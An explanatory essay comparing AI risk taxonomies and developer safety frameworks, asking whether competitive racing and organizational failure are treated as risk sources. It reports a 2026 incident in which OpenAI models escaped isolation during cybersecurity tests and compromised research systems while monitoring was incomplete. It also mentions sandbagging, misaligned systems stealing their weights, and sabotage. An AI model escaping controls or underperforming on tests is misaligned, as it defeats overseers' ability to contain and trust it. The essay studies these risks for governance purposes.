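# AI risk taxonomies that name developer racing and organizational failure as sources of risk

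## What is an AI risk taxonomy, and what does it mean to call racing a risk source?

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the harms that artificial intelligence could cause into categories according to a rule. Universities, governments, non-profits and AI companies all publish them. Most categories describe something an AI system does, such as discriminating, leaking private data or pursuing goals its makers never intended, or something a person does with one, such as writing malware. Some taxonomies also have a category for the conduct of the companies that build the systems, which may include competition that leads developers to release a model too early, or management that neglects safety. Other taxonomies have no such category, even where the same document discusses competition elsewhere.

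Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five published after 2020, and extracted 1,725 entries for *The AI Risk Repository*. They found that the documents used terms inconsistently. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

People use these lists to decide what to do about AI risks. Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use theirs as a checklist in design reviews and consult it when allocating resources, and that regulators use it to make vague terms such as "harm" more specific. Auditors can build a test plan from it, and researchers can look for entries that few people have studied. A listed risk is presumably more likely than an unlisted one to get a test, a budget or a reporting requirement.

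*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written for the AI auditing company Eticas, argues that listing risks is not enough, because a taxonomy that nobody can turn into tests works only as a glossary. Its worked example, the leaking of personal data, uses published benchmark results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The model revealed an email address that testers had placed in its context in 0% of trials with no prior example, 51% after one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84% after three. These results earned an E, the lowest grade on the company's scale. The same procedure would probably not work for competitive pressure, because prompting a model would not show whether its developer hurried. An auditor would need test schedules, records of release decisions and interviews with staff.

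Legal duties can also depend on how a risk is categorized. The European Union's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with its AI Act, has a chapter for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these developers must identify, assess, mitigate and report safety and security risks throughout the model's life. The AI Act ties "systemic risk" to a model's high-impact capabilities. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review, uses the term for risks that come from changes in behaviour, organizations or society, rather than directly from AI's capabilities. A race between developers fits the glossary's definition far more easily than the Act's.

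### What a sorting rule can show

Slattery and colleagues noticed that existing frameworks sorted risks either by how, when or why they come about, or by outcomes, such as a privacy breach or a weapon, without going into causes. Risks described in one way did not fit into a framework that used the other, so the team built two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was caused on purpose, and whether this happened before or after deployment (the model's release for use). The Domain Taxonomy groups risks into seven areas of harm.

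If a company releases a model without finishing its tests, a taxonomy that sorts risks by cause can record this immediately as a human decision before deployment. One that sorts strictly by outcome can record only the resulting fraud or injury, once it happens. The Domain Taxonomy does include "competitive dynamics" between developers, though that entry looks more like a cause than an outcome. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded, 62% arose after deployment and only 13% before it, and they warn that too much attention to the later stage may hide threats from development itself.

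Other rules for sorting risks have gaps too. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes IBM's AI Risk Atlas as sorting risks by where they originate: training data, inference (running the model), output, agentic behaviour, or a remaining category labelled "non-technical". A rushed release would presumably fall into that last category.

### Harm, hazard, risk factor, risk source

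AI writers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes, although the words have different meanings in the fields they come from. Suppose a cook is burned in a restaurant kitchen. The *harm* is the burn. The *hazard*, which safety engineers define as a potential source of harm, is the fryer full of hot oil. The *risk* combines how likely the burn is with how bad it would be, as defined in Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in an international technical vocabulary. A wet floor beside the fryer is a *risk factor* because it makes a burn more likely, though it can't burn the cook itself. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of poor cybersecurity, which makes it easier for malicious people to obtain and misuse a system.

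A *risk source* is a looser idea. ISO's international standard *Risk management* (2018) defines it as an element that "alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk", and adds that an event can be one. The fryer is a risk source under this definition, and so is the owner's order to stop mopping during lunch because the place across the street serves faster. On a generous reading, the definition also covers the place across the street.

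Calling racing a risk source is therefore a fairly modest claim. It means that when developers hurry because a rival might get there first, harm can follow, given other conditions such as a capable model and somebody willing to misuse it. Almost any upstream cause would qualify, including cheap computer chips, so an author who lists racing but not chips needs a further reason. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) supplies one. It divides catastrophic risks into four sources that "warrant intervention": malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, meaning systems that people cannot control. On that view, a cause gets its own heading when somebody can usefully act on it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead lists race dynamics under "risk amplifiers", which is closer to a risk factor. A cause can fit both definitions, as the restaurant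 owner's order does.

The ISO standard's definition of risk can cause confusion here, because writers on AI safety usually use "risk" to mean harm to people, whether or not a company's own objectives suffer. The standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad, and its guidelines concern risks that organizations face. By that definition, an AI company that might fall behind a competitor faces a risk, and a long safety evaluation could add to it.

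### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea that AI risk can come from a situation, as well as from a bad actor or a faulty machine, owes much to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article on the legal site Lawfare. Zwetsloot and Dafoe started from the prevailing division between misuse and accident risks. Misuse risks involve people who use AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, as in a phishing campaign with faked audio. Accident risks involve systems that behave in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings. They objected that both perspectives tend to focus attention on only the last step in a causal chain. Policymakers then focus on that step too, with ethical guidelines for users and engineers and punishment for culprits, and miss chances to intervene earlier.

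They proposed adding a structural perspective, where "structure" means the environment and incentives in which people make their decisions. With misuse or accident, changing one agent (a less malicious user, a more cautious engineer) could significantly reduce the chance of harm. With structural risks, they argued, such a change would in many situations leave the risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

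AI and structure affect each other. If AI allowed one state to track another's missile submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system had malfunctioned or been misused. To show how structure can change the way people build AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe used Uber's fatal self-driving crash of early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off. By this account, they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

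The crash is good evidence that looking only for a technical fault can miss other causes. It is a weaker example of a purely structural harm, because one manager could probably have prevented the death by insisting that the brake stay active. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, avoids this problem by treating structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate category. On this view, the Uber crash can be an accident with structural causes, and it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. A comment on the post suggests a finer scale, borrowed from law: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident. A company that knowingly skips a safety test would often fall in the middle of that scale, where neither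 "misuse" nor "accident" describes its conduct well.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described the structural perspective as complementing the misuse and accident perspectives, which agrees with the post's reading. Later lists still give structure its own heading. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes.

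### Racing and organizational failure are different things

The Uber engineers felt pressure both from the market and from inside the company, and the two are easy to confuse. *Racing* means developing or releasing AI faster than one otherwise would because a rival might get there first. It requires a rival, or at least the belief that one exists. *Organizational failure* is harm that arises from how a developer manages itself, including its internal checks, incentives and *safety culture*. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats danger in daily work. In a strong safety culture, Hendrycks and colleagues write, members see safety as a key objective rather than a constraint on their work, and they can raise problems without fear of retribution.

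Racing and organizational failure can each occur without the other. A monopolist can punish staff who report faults, let the product team approve its own releases, and leak a dangerous model through carelessness. A careful company in a race can hire more testers, run tests in parallel or release a smaller product without dropping any of its checks. Racing concerns speed. It becomes a "race to the bottom", according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, when competition drives actors to gradually reduce safety precautions, quality standards or oversight. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how one company cuts its testing to release sooner, others feel pressure to match it, and all of them end up spending less on safety than they would like, with little change in their positions in the race. This is a collective action problem, in which choices that are sensible for each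 actor leave all of them worse off.

Hendrycks and colleagues use historical accidents to show that organizations can fail without a race. Their clearest example is the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986, where an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. They also cite the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, which they attribute to a procedural failure and poor maintenance. This example is perhaps weaker, because the facility was a military laboratory during the Cold War and so was part of a rivalry. Their other main case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, has a similar weakness. The space race had largely faded by then, but their own account mentions a culture in which the pace of launches took priority over safety, so NASA was hurrying even without a close rival.

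Organizational failure and racing also have different remedies. New management or an outside audit can repair a poor safety culture at one company without slowing the race. Slowing a race requires binding several companies at once, through regulation or an agreement among them.

### What "third-party" does and does not guarantee

Authorship matters because a developer that writes a risk taxonomy is partly describing itself. A *developer taxonomy* comes from a company that builds advanced AI models, and a *third-party taxonomy* comes from academics, non-profits or public bodies that do not build them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that third-party evaluation offers greater scale and diversity than developers can manage alone, and is free from commercial and contractual ties to them.

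That freedom is often incomplete. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI for institutional support, and Dafoe later co-authored the Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the large majority of academic computer science faculty have worked for Big Tech or received its funding or awards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many experts on the most advanced systems hold shares in the companies that build them, and recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit.

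An organization's interests can also lead it to list more risks. An audit company such as Eticas has a commercial reason to favour risks that clients can pay it to test. Slattery and colleagues disclose that two of their ten authors work for a company that evaluates AI risks, and that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for the work but had no role in its design or reporting. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that disclosure and recusal can manage AI evaluators' financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

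None of this shows that anyone distorted a category to suit a sponsor or a cause. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) points out that having a conflict of interest does not imply acting on it. The label "third-party" guarantees only that the organization behind the list is not deciding whether its own model releases belong on it.

### A shortened evaluation

A hypothetical case illustrates the choice of categories. A developer plans to evaluate a new model for eight weeks before release, but after a rival launches a competing model, the developer's managers cut the evaluation to one week and release their own. A user then asks the developer's model for help with a cyberattack and gets it. The full eight weeks of testing would have caught the problem.

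Four things could be called the source of this harm: the user, the model, the company's decision to shorten the test, and the rival's launch. The attack would not have happened without the user, and the user would have had no help from the model if it had refused. The managers would have found the weakness before release if they had kept to eight weeks of testing, and they would have done so if the rival had not launched. The rival may still have tested its own model with great care.

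## What do developers' own taxonomies say about competition and their own conduct?

The cyberattack that followed the shortened evaluation would probably count as misuse in Google DeepMind's taxonomy, which Shah and colleagues set out in April 2025. They define misuse as harm that a user intentionally tells an AI system to cause against the developer's intent, which is what happened in the example. The managers' decision to shorten the test would not appear in the classification, although Shah and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that competition could lead developers to neglect safety.

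OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not make racing or organizational failure a category of risk. All three mention rivalry when they argue for common standards or joint action, and all three have published clauses that allow a rival's conduct to affect their own safeguards. Their executives and employees also talk about racing in public, sometimes more bluntly than the official documents do. Unlike an essay, which is not binding, a clause about rivals can loosen a safeguard.

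### Google DeepMind's four areas

Shah and colleagues wanted to explain how Google DeepMind would keep advanced AI from significantly harming humanity. They grouped together risks that have similar mitigations. Restricting who can use a model helps against both a biological attack and a cyberattack, for example, so both count as misuse. A cyberattack that an AI system launched on its own initiative would belong in a different area, because vetting users would not stop it.

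| Area | What happens | Key driver | Place in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user intentionally instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Main focus |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Main focus |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without knowing that it will | The real world is complex | Out of scope |
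| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single agent is at fault | "Incentives, culture, etc." | Out of scope |

"Knowingly" is used broadly here to cover any harm that stems from the AI system or its training and that the system could in principle predict. A loan model that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, even if it cannot put its bias into words. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user who hasn't mentioned being at a funeral has made a mistake, because it could not have predicted the harm.

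Shah and colleagues say the four areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and decline to call them a categorization. Their example of an overlap is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which combines misalignment with misuse. The four areas are closer to a division of labour for safety researchers than to a complete inventory of what could go wrong, which weakens any complaint that racing lacks a heading.

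Three of the four definitions refer to what the developer intended. Misuse and misalignment go against the developer's intent, and a mistake has consequences the developer did not intend. These definitions help a company decide what to do about users and models, but they leave little room for harm that starts with the company's own decisions. Managers who release a model before testing is finished don't intend the fraud that follows, so the fraud counts as misuse or a mistake. If a developer did intend harm, the case would fit none of the three, and it would not be structural either, because Shah and colleagues limit structural risks to harms that no human or AI intends.

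That leaves structural risks as the only category where racing could fit. As in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, a harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. The section on structural risks adds that the cause extends over a long period, so in principle people have plenty of time to counteract it. The shortened evaluation probably doesn't qualify, since better safety controls on one model would have stopped the attack, but the race behind it probably does. If one company had kept to its schedule, its rivals would still have hurried, and that pressure can build for years. "Incentives, culture, etc." also fairly describes what drives a race and what goes wrong in a badly run laboratory.

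Yet racing between developers is missing from the paper's examples of structural risk. At the level of the individual, Shah and colleagues mention AI entertainment and companions that distract people from real relationships, the loss of a sense of achievement as AI does more of people's work, and uncertainty about what to trust. For society as a whole they list:

- a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities
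- misinformation, inequality and surveillance that weaken democracy or entrench dictatorships
- the locking in of values, if everyone consults the same AI assistant about moral decisions
- the possibility that AI systems are conscious, and what people would then owe them.

The one global example is AI that upsets the balance between attack and defence by making deniable attacks easier. Competition could contribute to several of these, most obviously the gradual loss of control, since a firm or government that keeps humans in charge may fall behind one that does not. But those competitors would be the organizations using AI, and the paper does not link competition to the loss of control or the others.

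Shah and colleagues present the list as a selection of problems that others have pointed out, so leaving an item out does not mean they deny that it is a problem. They probably knew of the idea they omitted, since Dafoe co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 article.

Competition between developers appears instead in the paper's extended abstract, where the authors call technical work only half of the picture and ask for broader consensus on standards to prevent "a potential race to the bottom on safety due to competitive pressures". In the section on mistakes, they argue that severe harm from an honest AI mistake is unlikely in most settings but more plausible in military ones, where the stakes are extreme and competitive pressure could lead to deployment despite the risks. This is how racing is supposed to cause harm, but the authors apply the argument to armed forces and not to AI companies.

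Organizational failure gets even less direct attention. The paper mentions the Challenger disaster, in which upper management did not take low-level concerns seriously enough, but as an analogy for an AI system that splits a problem into parts and loses information between them. The paper does recommend some good organizational habits, such as keeping the team that attacks a model's safeguards separate from the team that builds them, so that the two do not share blind spots. It also predicts that ordinary safety engineering will keep mistakes from causing severe harm "as long as we continue to apply" it to AI, a condition that might not hold if developers are racing.

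### What the frontier safety frameworks track

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards follow. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches a "High" level of capability. If a model reaches a "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development and promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

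OpenAI tracks a capability only if the associated risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, and the capability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

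Racing falls outside this scheme because it is not a capability of a model. The exclusion is reasonable, since a threshold that triggers safeguards has to rest on something a laboratory can test. OpenAI also keeps a second list of "Research Categories". Some pose no direct danger, but OpenAI watches them because they could undermine the safeguards for everything else. One is *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. A rushed test can also mislead a company by making a dangerous model look harmless, but OpenAI lists only the case in which the model is responsible.

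Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. Another concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, where sabotage could make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside major AI companies. The last concerns AI that can automate research in key fields, especially AI research itself.

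At that last threshold, Anthropic comes close to listing a developer's own people as a danger. It recommends that every frontier developer show that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use its AI to cause a catastrophe. The controls should restrict employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". The recommendation covers a chief executive who deliberately abuses a model, but not one who shortens its safety tests to keep up with a competitor.

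Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) addresses severe risks that may arise from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. The previous version (September 2025) covered misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, the April update merged the last two categories.

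Public authorities have also drawn up lists of risks that include capabilities and leave out competition. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four systemic risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess under the Code. Developers took part in the consultations on the Code, but independent experts drafted it.

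### Rules for the company itself

All three frameworks contain rules about how the developer should run itself. These rules are meant to manage other risks, and none of the frameworks lists bad management as a risk.

Anthropic's rules are the most detailed. A Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions about training and release, and staff can report violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to that officer. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version of each Risk Report, the company's regular assessment of its models' dangers. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

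The company also acknowledges that such rules come under pressure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals partly because this work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and making the goals public makes the work harder to put off. The document does not list racing as a risk, but this passage describes fairly directly how racing could weaken a company's safety work.

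Anthropic has admitted to lapses too. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. The company had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the danger minimal. To avoid rushed work, it then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, having found that the shorter cycle made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In this case the time pressure came from a safety rule rather than from competition.

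OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its framework only in April 2026. According to the commentary on version 3.1, that section is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

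An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much can depend on matters outside the tracked categories. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, acknowledges that the company had not been monitoring every training and test run in which models could use tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring did not cover the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

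Cybersecurity was already a tracked category, so OpenAI had anticipated the danger. The failure was in a decision about where to apply monitoring, and perhaps in the judgment behind it. The company has not attributed the gap to competition. It responded by extending its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches, and by pausing part of its training for two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold and announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but kept using the existing version in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

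OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, again bases the company's approach on containing models, testing their alignment, monitoring them and blocking misuse. The company says less publicly about how its safety staff is organized, and outsiders have trouble finding out. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (August 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained.

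### When a rival's behaviour changes the safeguards

Competition has the most practical effect through clauses that let a developer adjust its safeguards in response to what others do. OpenAI's framework has a section on "marginal risk", the risk that one company adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

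Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The clause has a sensible rationale. Once anyone can get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, strict safeguards on another company's model prevent few attacks and burden legitimate users. But the clause could also contribute to a race to the bottom. If every developer adopted it and one reckless company released an unprotected model, each of the others could reduce its safeguards to slightly above that company's level without breaking its own rules. How far safeguards fell would depend on how strictly each company judged the effect on overall risk, and each would have an incentive to judge leniently.

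Anthropic has made a similar change and explained its reasons at greater length. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, replaced this approach by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

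Anthropic justifies the change by citing a "collective action problem". If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. To explain why its own commitments must be weaker, Anthropic uses nearly the same argument that third-party authors use to make racing a category of risk.

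The policy limits this effect in two ways. If Anthropic argues for going ahead partly because its models add little to a high industry-wide risk, it must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison influenced the decision, and what it has done to push for regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

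An appendix also describes how competitors' behaviour could make Anthropic more careful. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

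The first two commitments apply when Anthropic is well ahead or when everyone is careful. A close race in which some developers are careless, the situation people who warn about racing have in mind, meets neither condition. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, so the policy leaves the decision in such a race to the company's judgment.

Google DeepMind included a similar reservation in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025. It presented some mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant organizations adopted them, and it warned that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others did the same. This reservation is vaguer than OpenAI's or Anthropic's and includes no procedure for deciding that others have fallen short.

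### Common standards and public calls to slow down

Companies also mention competition when they ask for rules that would bind everyone. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced that version of its framework, it called for common standards and best practices for evaluating the safety of future models. Anthropic goes further in its policy, calling for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Where governments take on this role, Anthropic wants them to harmonize their requirements so that countries do not undercut each other.

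In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which companies or nations deploy AI systems that nobody can trust. It said these races could lead to catastrophe if the systems pursued dangerous goals or made innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. Google DeepMind's later taxonomy would class these risks as misalignment and mistakes. Anthropic also said that it had held back the first version of its Claude model in 2022 and released it only once the gap between it and publicly available systems had narrowed.

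The statements became more specific in 2026. In an open letter published on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their appeal to the government suggests that they did not expect their employers to manage this alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

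In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause. A waiting period that applies to everyone would reduce the advantage of racing, and on-site evaluators could notice organizational failures, such as a company skipping its own checks.

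OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, dated 21 October 2026, likewise lists "pacing the frontier" among the aims of AI policy. OpenAI wants to combine collective action among laboratories with government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring and coordination easier. The company left concrete proposals for a later publication. Two of the three companies have therefore described AI developers' incentives as a problem that governments should address, but in documents that do not classify risks.

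### Why leave it out of the categories?

Shah and colleagues explain why their paper, which is about technical solutions, sets structural risks aside. These risks form a much bigger category than the others, and each one often needs its own approach. They are also much harder for an individual developer to address, because they often require new norms or institutions. Shah and colleagues also think it unlikely that a single technical solution exists for most of them.

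These reasons are consistent with the rest of the paper. It sets aside every structural risk, including AI companions and machine consciousness, which would hardly embarrass Google DeepMind more than its competitors. It also excludes mistakes, on the grounds that they are less likely to cause severe harm. Anthropic's explanation of its 2026 rewrite also relies on the limits of what one company can do, and OpenAI's five criteria would exclude racing no matter who applied them. Ease of mitigation may or may not be a good basis for classifying risks, but the companies have not applied it selectively to leave racing out.

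The reasons apply less well to organizational failure, which a developer can mostly repair without new institutions or its rivals' cooperation. The remedies, such as Anthropic's reporting channels and outside reviews, are also similar enough to form a group under Google DeepMind's rule. A separate heading for organizational failure would require a developer to assess how likely such failures are and how bad they could be, as it does for cyberattacks. A developer could reply that its framework already covers governance and that a heading would add nothing, but a list of procedures doesn't require that assessment.

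Antitrust law may be another reason for caution, because competition authorities distrust agreements between rivals to slow down, whatever the motive. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 18 September 2026. The subscribers argued that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Before the suit, Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

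The lawsuit helps explain why companies hesitate to coordinate, but it does much less to explain the taxonomies. A company can call racing a danger in its own document without agreeing to anything with a competitor. Google DeepMind also published its four areas about 17 months before the suit, and Anthropic had written openly about competitive races two years before that. Fear of litigation could make developers more guarded about competition in everything they publish from now on.

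Critics of the industry can offer self-interest as a simpler explanation. A company that lists its own haste as a source of catastrophe gives regulators a reason to inspect its schedules and gives anyone who later sues over an injury evidence that it knew of the danger. Vague commitments are also easier to keep, and reviewers have complained that these frameworks are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's post on version 2, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but says the framework is not "much of a commitment" because it does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

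However, self-interest can explain almost anything a company writes. When Amodei published the November proposals, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were seeking rules that would favour them. Self-interest could therefore explain why developers talk about racing as well as why they leave it out of their taxonomies. The two explanations are compatible, since a company might like rules that bind its rivals and dislike categories that invite scrutiny of its own management. But because self-interest would explain either choice equally well, the claim that it motivates developers needs more specific evidence.

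Comparing developers' technical plans with plans by people who don't build frontier models would help explain why developers leave out racing and organizational failure. If academics who group risks by mitigation also leave them out, that grouping rule is probably the reason. If academics include organizational failure and developers do not, self-interest becomes a more plausible explanation. It would also help to compare documents from the same company. Developers have to describe material risks to investors once they sell shares to the public, and a company that treats competition as a danger to its safety standards in one document but leaves it out of another would need to explain the difference.

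Changes over time could distinguish the antitrust explanation from the others. Legal caution would look like the obstacle if developers began to list racing among their risks after regulators issued clear guidance that companies may discuss safety and pacing, but not if the guidance changed nothing. OpenAI's revision of the Preparedness Framework offers an earlier test, because the company can now learn from a failure in its own monitoring. OpenAI could add a category for such failures without waiting for any rival or regulator.

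Internal drafts would be the most direct evidence. They might show that an author proposed a category for the company's own conduct and lawyers or executives removed it, or that nobody thought of one. Companies rarely publish such drafts, but the subscribers' lawsuit might reveal some if it reaches the exchange of documents.

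## Which independent taxonomies make racing between developers a category?

Authors who don't build AI models disagree about where racing between developers belongs in a risk taxonomy. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, each list it among the main risks of AI. Others place it a level lower, as a condition, source or amplifier of other risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats it as an obstacle to managing them. One academic taxonomy has no entry for it. Whether authors list racing seems to depend a good deal on what they set out to classify.

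### A second tier of social conditions

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) includes racing in its taxonomy. The idea that a race could make AI more dangerous was already some years old. Critch and Krueger asked how AI could cause human extinction and which kinds of technical research might prevent it. They worried mainly about an AI system that would transform the world and that people could not stop, a property they named "prepotence". If such a system were also misaligned with human survival, deploying it could kill everyone.

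Critch and Krueger sorted risks by how many causal steps separate them from that outcome. Tier 1 risks are one step away. They are the different ways in which such a system could come into use, and a series of questions about its developers tells them apart:

- Was no single team responsible? Then the work of separate groups combined into something dangerous.
- Did the team fail to recognize how powerful the system was or would become?
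- Did the team know about the power but wrongly believe that the system was aligned?
- Did the system come into use against the team's wishes, for example through an accident or a theft?
- If the answer is no each time, the team deployed the system willingly, out of malice, indifference or confusion.

Critch and Krueger describe Tier 2 risks as hazardous social conditions that make Tier 1 events more likely. They discuss four: "unsafe development races", the economic displacement of people by machines, the weakening of human abilities through reliance on AI, and a breakdown in discussion of extinction risk.

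In an unsafe development race, two teams compete to build powerful AI in the hope of gaining wealth or power, and each takes risks that society would consider irresponsible. Both teams may understand the danger and still move resources away from safety. Critch and Krueger connect these races to every Tier 1 risk. Racing teams are more likely to misjudge a system's power or alignment, less likely to coordinate with each other, and less able to secure a system against theft or accidental release. If one team is a military or terrorist organization, it might deploy its system on purpose in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors.

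This breadth is a good reason to have a second tier. Each Tier 1 case follows exactly one branch of the questions, but a race makes all five outcomes more likely, so a Tier 1 entry for racing would overlap with all the others.

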